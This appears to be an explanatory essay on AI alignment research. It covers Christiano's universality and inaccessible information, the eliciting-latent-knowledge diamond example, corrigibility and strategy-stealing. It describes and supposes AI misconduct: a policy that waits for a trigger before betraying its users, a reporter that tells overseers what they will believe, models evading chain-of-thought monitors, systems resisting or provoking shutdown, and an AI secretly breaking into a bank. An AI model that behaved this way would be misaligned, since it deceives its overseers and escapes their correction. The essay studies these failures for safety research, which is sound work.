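Step 2 assumes that the agent keeps choosing actions the overseer would reward. But an agent could have learned to behave well until it sees the factors of a particular number that nobody can factor today. It would behave perfectly throughout training, and arguably it wouldn't yet "know" that it would betray anyone. Knowing what the agent knows now is not enough to rule this out, so someone would have to find the situations in which it would fail.

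The overseer must also be sound. If it consists of a vast number of people consulting one another, harmful ideas could spread among them. Christiano proposed having a similar group look for the best argument that something has gone wrong in a computation, and discard the answer if the argument holds up. The hope is that anything inside the overseer that can subvert it must in some sense know how to do so, and that a universal checker would therefore know too. *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) refines the idea of universality to explain this check.

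Step 1 assumes that U exists, which the sceptic about H disputes. If the policy that adds a compound to a city's water has worked out that the compound causes cancer, an informed overseer can condemn adding it. (If the policy doesn't know either, the overseer may miss the harm, but the policy isn't hiding it.) Knowing what the policy knows is less help if people have no words for the harm, and it may be no help in deciding whether people who share their memories have consented. An informed overseer can tell us what will happen, but we still need a standard for judging it.

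### Whose trust counts?

Dominance is relative to the judge. Christiano says that a debate he judges himself might be universal from his own viewpoint, but one judged by Alice would not be unless he believed that she knew everything he knows. So a company's engineers might correctly conclude, from their own viewpoint, that their system serves its users, while users with different beliefs disagree. Christiano doesn't find this especially troubling, because it is true of any product and the engineers can decide to defer to the users. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief, which wouldn't depend on a judge, but he notes that philosophers have worked on very similar problems without making the kind of progress he needs.

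The condition also requires the overseer to know every particular fact that the judge knows. A reader pointed this out using the example of a random number the judge has just thought of. The overseer can't know the number, so the judge will never adopt the overseer's estimate. The reader suggested a weaker condition that allows the judge to keep private knowledge as long as further information about the overseer and the policy adds nothing to the overseer's estimate of X.

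Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose the judge is about to cross the southern of two bridges, and only she knows which one she will take. The overseer knows that the northern bridge is safe and the southern one isn't. If she asks whether her bridge is safe, the overseer can only give a probability of 0.5. But if she learns what it believes about each bridge, she knows that hers is unsafe. This changes her mind, so the weaker condition fails too. Christiano agreed that a definition without this requirement would be better. The problem seems minor in practice, because the judge could tell the overseer which bridge she is taking. It is more serious for know-how that she can't put into words.

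That kind of know-how causes trouble if the people inside the overseer see only fragments, as Christiano wants for safety. They lose skills such as expert translation, so the overseer doesn't know everything we know and can't be universal from our viewpoint. We could call it universal from a more limited viewpoint that lacks the same skills. But another reader objected that people shouldn't normally trust a viewpoint less informed than their own, and that Christiano had given no reason to make an exception.

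Christiano answered that you should be fairly happy if someone convinced you that a version of you who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to yield good outcomes. He said the system might cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have foreseen, but overall you shouldn't expect a safety problem. He also admitted that a system universal only from a limited viewpoint "may or may not be OK", and he expected to change the definition before anyone had to rely on it.

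This reply is reasonable if the missing knowledge has little to do with how the policy gets its rewards. It is weaker if training searches through many plans, because a plan whose only flaw is in its chemistry will look perfect to an overseer who knows no chemistry. The definition gives some protection, since the overseer must still match any of the policy's beliefs that the limited judge would find credible. The remaining danger comes from beliefs that the limited judge would dismiss but we, knowing more, would take seriously.

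### Which beliefs count?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour doesn't reveal preferences. A comment on *Towards formalizing universality*, apparently by Armstrong since its author claims the proof as his own, objects that behaviour doesn't reveal beliefs either. If an agent isn't perfectly rational, many different beliefs could explain what it does, so what it believes depends on our interpretation. The commenter sees the Spanish speaker and the liar as just two examples of a much more general problem.

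Christiano's reply to a different reader, who doubted that simple algorithms have beliefs at all, answers this fairly well. The overseer has to dominate the beliefs that every reasonable method attributes to a computation, so he doesn't assume that there is a fact about what the computation believes. We could say that a program for addition has beliefs about which operations will please God, but the overseer's task gets harder only if the computation does work that makes its beliefs accurate. An overseer also doesn't have to choose one interpretation, as a machine that acts on someone's preferences must, where the choice could be disastrous if the right interpretation differs from the wrong one by a minus sign. If one method attributes to C the opposite of everything C has learned, those beliefs will mostly be false, and a sensible judge won't prefer them to the overseer's.

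The test then depends on which methods we count as reasonable. If we allow too few, the overseer can pass without noticing a hidden plan, but if we allow too many, it has to match beliefs that come from the method rather than the computation.

Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, treats ascription universality as a form of honesty. On his reading, a system has this property if its explicit beliefs contain as much information, relative to what we know, as any other way of attributing beliefs to it. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* objects that an automatic streetlight would pass this test. When the lamp is on, it "believes" that it is dark outside, and there is nothing more to find out about its beliefs. But a streetlight would make a useless overseer. The same source tentatively suggests that the honesty test describes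 the system under oversight. That seems a sensible way to combine the two definitions, since an overseer can easily match a system that hides nothing. Christiano thought Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run, though harder to use in his own arguments.

Both versions have trouble with a policy that no longer contains the reasoning that produced it. Suppose that a program searches for the best moment to betray its users, writes down what to do in each situation, and then deletes the search, leaving only a table of situations and actions. No reasonable method would attribute a plan to the table, so the table would count as honest, and an overseer could match all its beliefs and still miss the betrayal. The remedy is to let C be the whole training process, which includes the search. Christiano recommends the same when people select one computation from a great many,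 because one of them may deceive the overseer by chance. The overseer then has to follow everything that happened in training, which usually takes far more computing than running the finished policy once.

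## What if the policy's knowledge cannot be brought out by training?

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) explains why we may fail to learn what a policy knows by the easiest method, which is to train it to answer questions and then ask. Training rewards answers that we can check, and we may have no way to check some of what a capable model knows.

### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

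We can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by waiting for her to speak and correcting the model whenever it is wrong. To predict her well, the model may build up a detailed picture of her thoughts. But we can't use the same method to train it to describe that picture, because nobody can look up what she was thinking. We can only ask the model what she would say under various conditions.

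A fact is accessible, in Christiano's sense, if we can check it using other accessible facts. It is also accessible if we get it by transfer, meaning that the simplest model that gives us some accessible facts also gives us this one correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might go on to predict the next month. The accessible facts are the smallest set closed under checking and transfer. To build this set, we start with what we can observe, add whatever we can check or get by transfer from that, and repeat until nothing new comes in. Everything else is inaccessible. These are some of Christiano's candidates:

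| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What is on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Has someone broken into my computer? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. The network might contain something that amounts to the mass of Jupiter. But it was trained only to predict where the planets would appear, and people without a theory of gravity couldn't grade its answers about mass.

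One reader questioned whether transfer gives us access to information, since a model that passes every check might still mislead us about what we can't check. Christiano replied that the weight of Neptune is accessible only if the model gives the right weight, so a model that says 100 kilograms doesn't make it accessible. The reader answered that this is little help to people who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. That seems correct, because Christiano's definition covers every fact that training gets the model to report correctly, and we have good reason to rely on only some of those facts.

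### Why danger needs less than flourishing

Inaccessible facts would matter less if people could do well without them. Christiano doubts that they could, and gives the example of a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. The company would use up everything it didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and its research would stop. He worries that people who direct AI systems by easily checked numbers will likewise lose to systems that take the whole situation into account.

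He also points out that a system that serves people needs access to one particular quantity, how far a plan helps people flourish, while a dangerous system can pursue any accessible long-term goal that gaining influence helps with. For example, "total reward over the next 50 years" might become accessible by transfer from "total reward over the next 50 minutes". Suppose there are 1,000 long-term goals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being accessible. The chance that human flourishing is accessible is then 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one goal is accessible is more than 99.99 per cent. These figures are invented, and somebody would still have to build a system with such a goal, on purpose or by accident.

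Christiano concluded that amplification and debate will eventually run into inaccessible knowledge, which amplification never produces and so never passes on to the systems distilled from it. In the terms of his 2016 essay, the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge is an obstruction. It is more worrying than the random function in one person's head, because inaccessible knowledge can predict new cases. An example would be a pattern in past harvests that a network finds by trial and error and that nobody can justify except by its record. When a reader asked for examples, Christiano mentioned which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating the user. He knew of no approach, including amplification, that made progress on this problem. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, because it deals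 with more obvious gaps between people and the systems they train, such as those in speed and experience.

Shah, who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, was less sure that the problem lies in hidden knowledge. He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning continues to work well over that time. If AI systems inherit this property, the main risk is that they will reason well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

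Another reader was more pessimistic than Christiano and thought there was probably an inherent trade-off between safety and performance. A system that pursues paperclips can reason directly about how to make them. A system trained by debate has to reason about what would convince a judge, and one trained by amplification about what a person would come up with, which makes both less effective. The reader expected any method of bringing out hidden knowledge to also reduce performance or create a new vulnerability. A method that produced honest answers with almost no loss of performance would refute this unproven prediction, and the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Christiano founded, set out to find one.

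### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. Another part searches for actions that lead to footage people would like.

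Some of these actions keep thieves out. Others might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the predicted footage would look just as good. More cameras might help for a while, but the search could then find plans that make the footage from all of them look good while the diamond is gone.

To predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor must represent the tampering in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers are also true in cases where people can't be sure.

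They test this plan by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of linked variables and the probabilities that connect them. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while the people have a variable for where the diamond is. Training could then produce either of these reporters:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is.
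- The human simulator looks only at the footage and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" would be as follows:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| The thief tampers with the camera clumsily and takes the diamond | No | No |
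| The thief tampers with the camera undetectably and takes the diamond | No | Yes |

People can't label the undetectable theft correctly, because it fools them too. In the other cases both reporters give the same answers and get the same score, so training on these labels doesn't favour the direct translator. Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get three wrong, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores perfectly, while the direct translator answers those three correctly and is marked wrong.

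Christiano described a similar model in 2020. It treats every question as asking which answer will please the person training it. This model could be simpler than an honest one, because it only has to make that substitution, while an honest model needs extra mechanisms to put its hidden knowledge into words.

This case poses no philosophical difficulty. People understand what it means for a diamond to be gone, and the predictor has already inferred that this one is. Christiano and colleagues chose such an example so that nobody could blame a failure on vague concepts.

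### Teaching people what the predictor knows

They looked for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for any situation, however unlikely, in which the method would fail.

One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the observers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers look only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that copies the observers gets this case wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 weaknesses gets it right, but it will still miss an attack that relies on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

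The builder can respond by teaching people more. AI assistants trained by amplification or debate could do science on people's behalf and explain the results, so that an operator could label much harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this training works as well as anyone could hope. They object that gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, may acquire knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. They compare a program that predicts how a protein folds with one that also explains why it folds that way. The second program could easily take far more computation to train.

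The goal is a method that uses only slightly more computation than training the predictor without a reporter. If matching the predictor's knowledge by explainable steps takes ten times as much computation, people will understand only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons like the best-informed people possible within the computation limit will then pass every test, but it will fail when an attack uses something those people never learned. So even perfect amplification can fall short if training reaches the same knowledge with less computation, by a route nobody can follow.

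People might still understand the predictor by studying it directly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe, along with a viewer that lets us watch ourselves walking around. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to familiar objects, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it. This somewhat supports the idea that people can judge policies they could never have constructed. However, nobody has explained how people would recognise the right match for every predictor they might face, and the best predictor may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond in a simple way.

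### Making honesty the cheaper option

Since the labels can't separate the reporters, another approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. For instance, training could favour the simpler reporter. This works while the predictor is small, because the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But as the predictor grows, the dictionary may have to grow with it. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator may end up simpler.

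A subtler version penalizes the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later tears where people can see it. The predictor might compute the theft at step 40 and the torn screen at step 100. The direct translator can answer "no" at step 40, but the human simulator needs the result from step 100 to determine whether people will find out. If each step adds one point to the penalty, the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, has a penalty 60 points lower.

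The breaker then imagines a thief whose tampering nobody will ever notice, and who will take the diamond only if the tampering succeeds. At step 20 the predictor may not have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could therefore stop as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is there or that people will believe it is. In ordinary training cases this shortcut gives the right answer sooner, so the penalty for computation now favours a reporter that does not report the theft.

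These counterexamples describe what could happen, but training on easy questions may well produce honest reporters in practice. Christiano and colleagues focused on the worst case because a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

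### Handing the question to people who come later

Even a perfect reporter would answer only what Christiano and colleagues call narrow questions, which people already understand and which have clear answers. A person could ask whether she will be alive and well fed tomorrow, but not whether the distant consequences of a plan are good. An appendix to their report explains how narrow answers might still define what is good. Take a person called Clara, whose AI system is considering many possible actions:

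1. Clara asks about the versions of herself that could exist tomorrow. In one possible future she has eaten, and in another she has missed a meal. She picks the version she would most like to put in charge of her decisions.
2. The system predicts whom that version would pick for the following day, if she could also ask questions and get honest answers.
3. This repeats for a very long time. Any version may pick someone wiser, or even a machine, instead of her own successor.
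4. The system takes the action that it predicts the last delegate in the chain would like best.

Clara judges only the next day, which she understands, and leaves the distant future to people who have had time to learn more. On this account, a policy in H behaves well if the last delegate would like what it does, even if nobody alive today could say why. This is a form of indirect normativity, but the delegates live ordinary lives in futures the system is considering, instead of thinking in an invented environment. Unlike the people in Ω, who start afresh each morning, they can learn things that take years.

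The definition covers all three versions of the compound in the city's water. If the policy knows that the compound causes cancer, an honest reporter can tell Clara. If the compound changes how people pay attention to one another, Clara lacks the words to ask about it, but a later delegate who has them might object. If the compound lets the members of a household share their memories, later delegates would have to decide what consent means for such a household.

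The chain of delegation may not end somewhere good. If each handover has a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake, the chance of getting through ten years of daily handovers, or 3,650 in total, without one is about 2.6 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, because everyone's choices today affect the kind of person they will be tomorrow. This is a good answer to the complaint that the procedure introduces a new danger, but it doesn't show that the last delegate would be wise. They say themselves that it is "not at all clear" that the process leads somewhere good.

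Christiano and colleagues argue that the system also needs very little ability to predict what people will think centuries from now. It can predict that future people will be unhappy if they are dead or powerless, so it can keep people safe, gain resources and influence for them, and wait until they know what they want.

### An advertisement for paperclips

The greater danger is that somebody steers the chain without Clara noticing. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a person to decide, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. No single day between the advertisement and the decision looks wrong, and narrow questions won't reveal the manipulation.

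Their solution relies on the fact that manipulation takes careful selection. Clara could have watched many other advertisements, and she had no strong preference among them beforehand. Suppose there are 1,000 versions of her who each watched a different one. The version who saw the paperclip advertisement scores a world full of paperclips at 100, and the other 999 score it at −10. The average is −9.89, so the system should reject that world, even though nobody has identified the advertisement as manipulation.

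The system could also try to manipulate people into being pleased with whatever it does. The people who evaluate a possible future must therefore not be the ones living in it, so that brainwashing the inhabitants doesn't improve that future's score.

Averaging can go wrong even when there is no manipulator. If people could reason well only in air of a certain composition and slowly went mad in any other, most of the possible versions of Clara would be mad, and the average would favour their opinions. Christiano and colleagues suggest a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which conditions count as normal and which possible futures to average over, and different choices could give different verdicts. In the earlier case of the adviser who lives both alone and in a household that shares its memories, the average of the two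 orders was exactly 0.5, which gave no verdict.

The procedure also needs the system to say what Clara would think in futures that never happen. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a solution for narrow questions would provide these answers, and they present the whole proposal as a rough illustration. Still, it is the fullest answer so far to the question of what is good beyond our reach. It requires honest reports about ordinary facts, but nobody today has to understand a policy in H.

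### Reading a model's unspoken concepts

Researchers have recently learned to read some of what language models represent but don't write. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts that a model's internal activity is "poised to verbalize". The lens measures how each piece of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. They call the set of representations it finds the J-space.

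The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought, while the rest is automatic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of the network's intermediate layers. They wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, whose team was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and points out that the findings don't settle whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has subjective experiences.

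For the diamond problem, it matters more that people can use the lens without trusting the model's answers. If "the camera is showing a fake" were among the concepts a predictor was ready to express, people might find it with the lens even if the reporter said that all was well.

But the lens finds concepts by their effect on what the model writes. It could miss knowledge that helps a model predict footage but never becomes available to put into words, which is the knowledge Christiano worried about. If models resemble the brain in this respect, most of their processing lies outside the J-space. The lens might also find "the diamond is safe" in the human simulator, because the simulator is about to report it. To use the lens as a lie detector, we would need a way to distinguish concepts that describe the world from concepts that describe what people will believe.

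### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

A simpler way to learn what a model knows is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. People or other AI systems can monitor this text for signs of trouble. As long as a model has to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems, some of its knowledge comes out in human language without anyone building a reporter. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

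In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought, compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra did significantly worse in this respect than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

Forkast reports that chain-of-thought "controllability" rose from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra, and treats this as an improvement. If the figure measures how well a model can change its written reasoning on request, the increase is bad for monitoring. A model that can shape its reasoning to fit an instruction can also shape it to satisfy a monitor, so the written reasoning, like any other answer, may be what people want to hear.

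OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside seemingly unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Its tests also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore behave better while people become less able to check why. Better test results are reassuring only if the tests cover every situation that matters, and a policy that fools people only when they can't detect it would also pass these tests.

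Part of the concern is that Astra is a looped Transformer. Most language models are Transformers, networks that process text through a series of layers. A looped Transformer can send its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text, so it can do more work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less alarmed by the effect on Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning.

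Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring. A company acting alone might not be able to keep to such a standard. If models that reason without writing perform better, a company whose models reason in readable text will fall behind, as Christiano feared would happen to people who rely only on what they can check.

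## Is it enough that the policy avoids disaster and leaves humans in control?

People who can't follow a policy's reasoning can still ask less of it. In an appendix to his 2016 essay, Christiano considered a policy that is excellent at everything except understanding what people would value on reflection. Amplification may never supply that understanding, since people may need more than a day to work out what they value. He thought this obstruction was unimportant, because a policy on the near side of it could still know three basic things:

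1. People don't want anything terrible to happen.
2. They want to stay in control of the AI systems they build.
3. They don't want their own system to fall behind its competitors, so it should fight to keep its influence as hard as it can without causing disaster or taking control away from them.

Such a policy would keep people safe and in charge, learn more about their values by interacting with them, and then help them get what they want. For example, the policy that runs a city's water supply wouldn't have to know whether sharing memories is good for the members of a household. It would keep the compound out of the water and wait for the residents to decide.

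This argument has four premises. A policy that knows little about people must still understand what counts as a terrible outcome, as human control and as falling behind. Its mistakes about these must be small enough for people to survive and correct. It must be able to compete without knowing what people will eventually use their influence for. And people must still be able to use that influence well by then.

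### A rough idea of what is terrible

Christiano accepted that the policy would lack a nuanced understanding of what people consider terrible, so it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term. He didn't think this was catastrophic overall.

A reader objected that this is the plot of Yudkowsky's stories about genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Control may not help, because machines think much faster than people. If a system takes 1,000 actions a second and its owner needs ten seconds to notice a problem and press a stop button, the system will take 10,000 actions before it stops.

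Caution is a fair answer to this objection when waiting does little harm. But almost any large action might turn out to be terrible, and a policy that waits for permission each time will fall behind one that doesn't. A policy therefore has to trade off avoiding disaster against keeping up, and the worse it is at judging which outcomes are terrible, the more of one it must give up to get the other.

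A rough idea of human values is enough to recognise that a compound that causes cancer is bad, but it might miss the harm in a compound that subtly changes how people pay attention to one another. People who stayed in control could remove the second compound later, but only if they still noticed what they had lost, and the compound might have changed their ability to notice it.

### More than an off switch

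Christiano developed the idea of staying in control in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps him find out whether he built the right system and correct any mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify his preferences, and keep effective control of his resources. It should also help him ensure that his AI systems keep doing all this. He credits Yudkowsky with introducing the concept to AI and Robert Miles with naming it.

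Other researchers usually mean something narrower. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The system shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, and it doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. Any systems it builds must also shut down when someone presses the button. Otherwise, the original system pursues its ordinary goal.

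A machine could meet these conditions and still be dreadful. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, imagines one that hurts a randomly chosen person each day and does nothing else, but never resists anyone who wants to switch it off or modify it. That machine doesn't help anyone in the way Christiano's definition requires.

Even getting a system with a fixed goal to accept shutdown is hard. Suppose the system expects to score 10 if it keeps running. Unless shutdown is also worth exactly 10, it has a reason to influence whether it gets shut down. If shutdown is worth 9, it has a reason to resist, and if shutdown is worth 11, it has a reason to get someone to press the shutdown button.

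Christiano wanted to avoid this balancing act with an "act-based" agent, which serves people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about the agent itself. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because that is what the overseer wants. He thinks the agent needs only a rough model of people to predict this, or to predict that they don't want it to lie.

Yudkowsky suggested that such predictions seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that it is easier to work out whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent a deceptive plan, so a system clever enough to deceive people on purpose should also be able to tell that they would object. This seems right for deliberate deception, but it helps less when a plan misleads people as a side effect the system never considers.

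### A target that is easier to hit

If a system shares your long-term goals and defers to you only to achieve them, a small difference between its goals and yours can make it your adversary. A corrigible system that is slightly wrong about what you want still knows that you would prefer it to be less wrong, so it helps you correct it and tries to build successors that understand you better.

Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction". He compares the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where one slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small stumbles lead back to the path. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a related argument for AI systems that follow instructions safely. On this view, safety depends mostly on a system's motivation to reject options for going rogue. Because this motivation applies to actions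 rather than distant outcomes, it tolerates more error than long-term goals would.

The best reason to prefer the minimal standard to a complete definition of what is good is that people don't have to get the definition exactly right at the start. An amplified system's values can drift a little, as long as it keeps helping people notice and correct the drift.

Christiano admitted that small changes to a system could still throw it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility might fail in situations unlike those in training. Yudkowsky also worried that a system might seem corrigible while it is weak, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the principle behind its behaviour with greater intelligence. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, so there would be no explicit principle to reconsider. He gave about a 50 per cent chance of finding a clean concept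 of corrigibility that people can state in advance.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In some games, such as noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies this idea to competition with AI systems that don't share our goals. He assumes that whatever strategy such a system uses to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size can use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence.

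Influence is flexible if it helps with many different goals, as money and secure territory do. The minimal standard depends on influence being flexible because the policy must keep up with rivals before anyone knows what people ultimately want. If rivals who already know their goals have a lasting advantage, people may finish their reflection and find little left to decide.

Suppose an unaligned system starts with a tenth of the world's wealth, and people with corrigible systems have the rest. If both groups' wealth grows by 8 per cent a year, their shares stay the same. If the unaligned system's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year instead, its share rises to 41 per cent after a century and 81 per cent after two.

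Some strategies have no human equivalent. For instance, an AI system could threaten to kill people, who might have no comparable threat to make in return. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

A reader of Christiano's corrigibility essay suggested that human control may itself be a handicap. If a person can always overrule an AI system, nobody can trust that system's promises more than they trust the person. An AI system built to enforce a treaty can't be corrigible by either side. Christiano replied that binding agreements are a separate problem, because if people find any way to commit themselves, they can do that first and then delegate the work to a corrigible system. This is a good reply, provided people can make commitments as quickly and reliably as machines can.

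Dai pointed out that Christiano's assumption is a goal to work towards. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name and explained that he had meant the assumption to be made for the sake of argument, as in "if strategy-stealing works, this AI system leads to an acceptable outcome".

### Whose idea of control?

Dai also argued that corrigibility conflicts with long-term success. People misjudge what will help them, for example when they don't understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. A system that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that knows its owner's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill, and unaligned rivals will exploit the difference.

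Christiano replied that he had in mind preferences like wanting to make money and stay in control of it, or to acquire influence that one can use later. He did not mean instructions like starting a car company because car companies are profitable. Dai suspected that Christiano was using "preferences" in two ways, meaning narrow preferences when he argued that the system is safe and broad ones when he argued that it can compete.

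Christiano then said that corrigibility is about short-term preferences "on reflection". A person may not be able to tell whether she is in control, so a system that serves her wish to be in control can't rely only on her current beliefs. The narrow preferences were used in the training step, whereas the finished system would learn from an even smarter one that had all the information its rivals had about which resources are valuable.

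Suppose a woman presses the off button, but the system believes that she would want it to keep running if she thought about it properly. Dai argued that Christiano's corrigible system would resist her, which would violate the 2015 conditions. Christiano accepted that ideas such as "shut down" and "remain in control" must be interpreted as the person would understand them on reflection. He thought that if a system well calibrated about people decided not to be corrigible, we should expect it to be right on average. Another reader, riceissa, noted that people disagree with their reflective selves about many things, so a system that follows the reflective self will probably leave the actual person unhappy.

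This weakens the claim that the minimal standard needs little knowledge of human values. If control means what a person thinks it means today, the system can leave her in charge in name only. If it means what she would think after reflection, the standard depends on idealised deliberation, and she may reach different conclusions depending on the order of her experiences. The two meanings mostly agree in ordinary cases. For example, a locked door or a stolen password takes away control under both. They are most likely to differ when a policy in H has changed her situation in ways she doesn't understand.

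### What a company doesn't measure

Giving the policy signs of control that anyone can check does not avoid these difficulties. Christiano's example of a company that decides everything by testing easily measured numbers shows why.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year and can spend 10 of it on maintaining its software. Each year it skips this work, it keeps the 10, but its earnings fall by 5 per cent from the following year onwards. Every year it tests both options and compares that year's profits. Skipping the work always gives the higher profit, because the damage comes after the test has ended. By the tenth year the company makes a profit of 63, while a rival that always did the work makes 90.

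A longer test would catch this loss. It would miss other losses, such as those of customers' goodwill, regulators' trust or the ability to hire good people, unless somebody knew to measure them. Rivals can also hide what the company would lose in a bargain, so it may give up something important for what looks like an excellent gain.

Control over a machine can weaken in the same way. A city might measure how quickly its water system responds to the stop button and how promptly it files reports. The system could score perfectly on both for ten years while the city's engineers forgot how to run the supply without it, so that pressing the button would leave the city without water.

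In 2020 Dai asked Christiano whether even short-term preferences on reflection might be inaccessible information, which we can neither check nor obtain by training on facts we can check. Christiano agreed, saying that these preferences depend on "how good is this situation actually?", which is an inaccessible judgment. If unaligned systems recognise a valuable resource and aligned ones don't, he counts that as a failure to build competitive aligned AI. He added that he hadn't become more pessimistic about amplification and was trying to identify its hard cases.

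The concession only partly undermines the premise that the three notions are easy. A child can understand what it means to control a company, but an experienced director may not be able to tell whether she still controls hers. So "control" can have a clear meaning for a policy in H even if nobody can find out whether the policy respects it. That helps define good behaviour, but a policy still has to act on its best guess.

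### Helpfulness in small pieces

A system made by amplification also has to get its understanding of corrigibility from people who may see only fragments of each task. Dai feared that this understanding would be lost, just as a translator's skill is lost when no worker sees the whole sentence.

Dai described how he tries to be corrigible. He builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what a request means. He then looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and, above all, keeping the user in control. He can't explain much of this judgment in words, and it applies to the whole situation, so overseers who saw only small pieces couldn't make full use of it. He concluded that he saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

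In one of Dai's examples, a man asks his AI system to make some money. The system breaks into his bank without leaving a trace, because it doesn't know that he would consider this wrong. Christiano regards this as incompetence rather than a failure of corrigibility. The system would fail to be corrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew that the man would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual means of keeping him informed.

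Christiano thinks these failures are easier to prevent, because a system has to do something extra to fail in these ways. He also thinks a competent system would know better than to rob a bank, and that a mistake of that size wouldn't push the system out of the basin.

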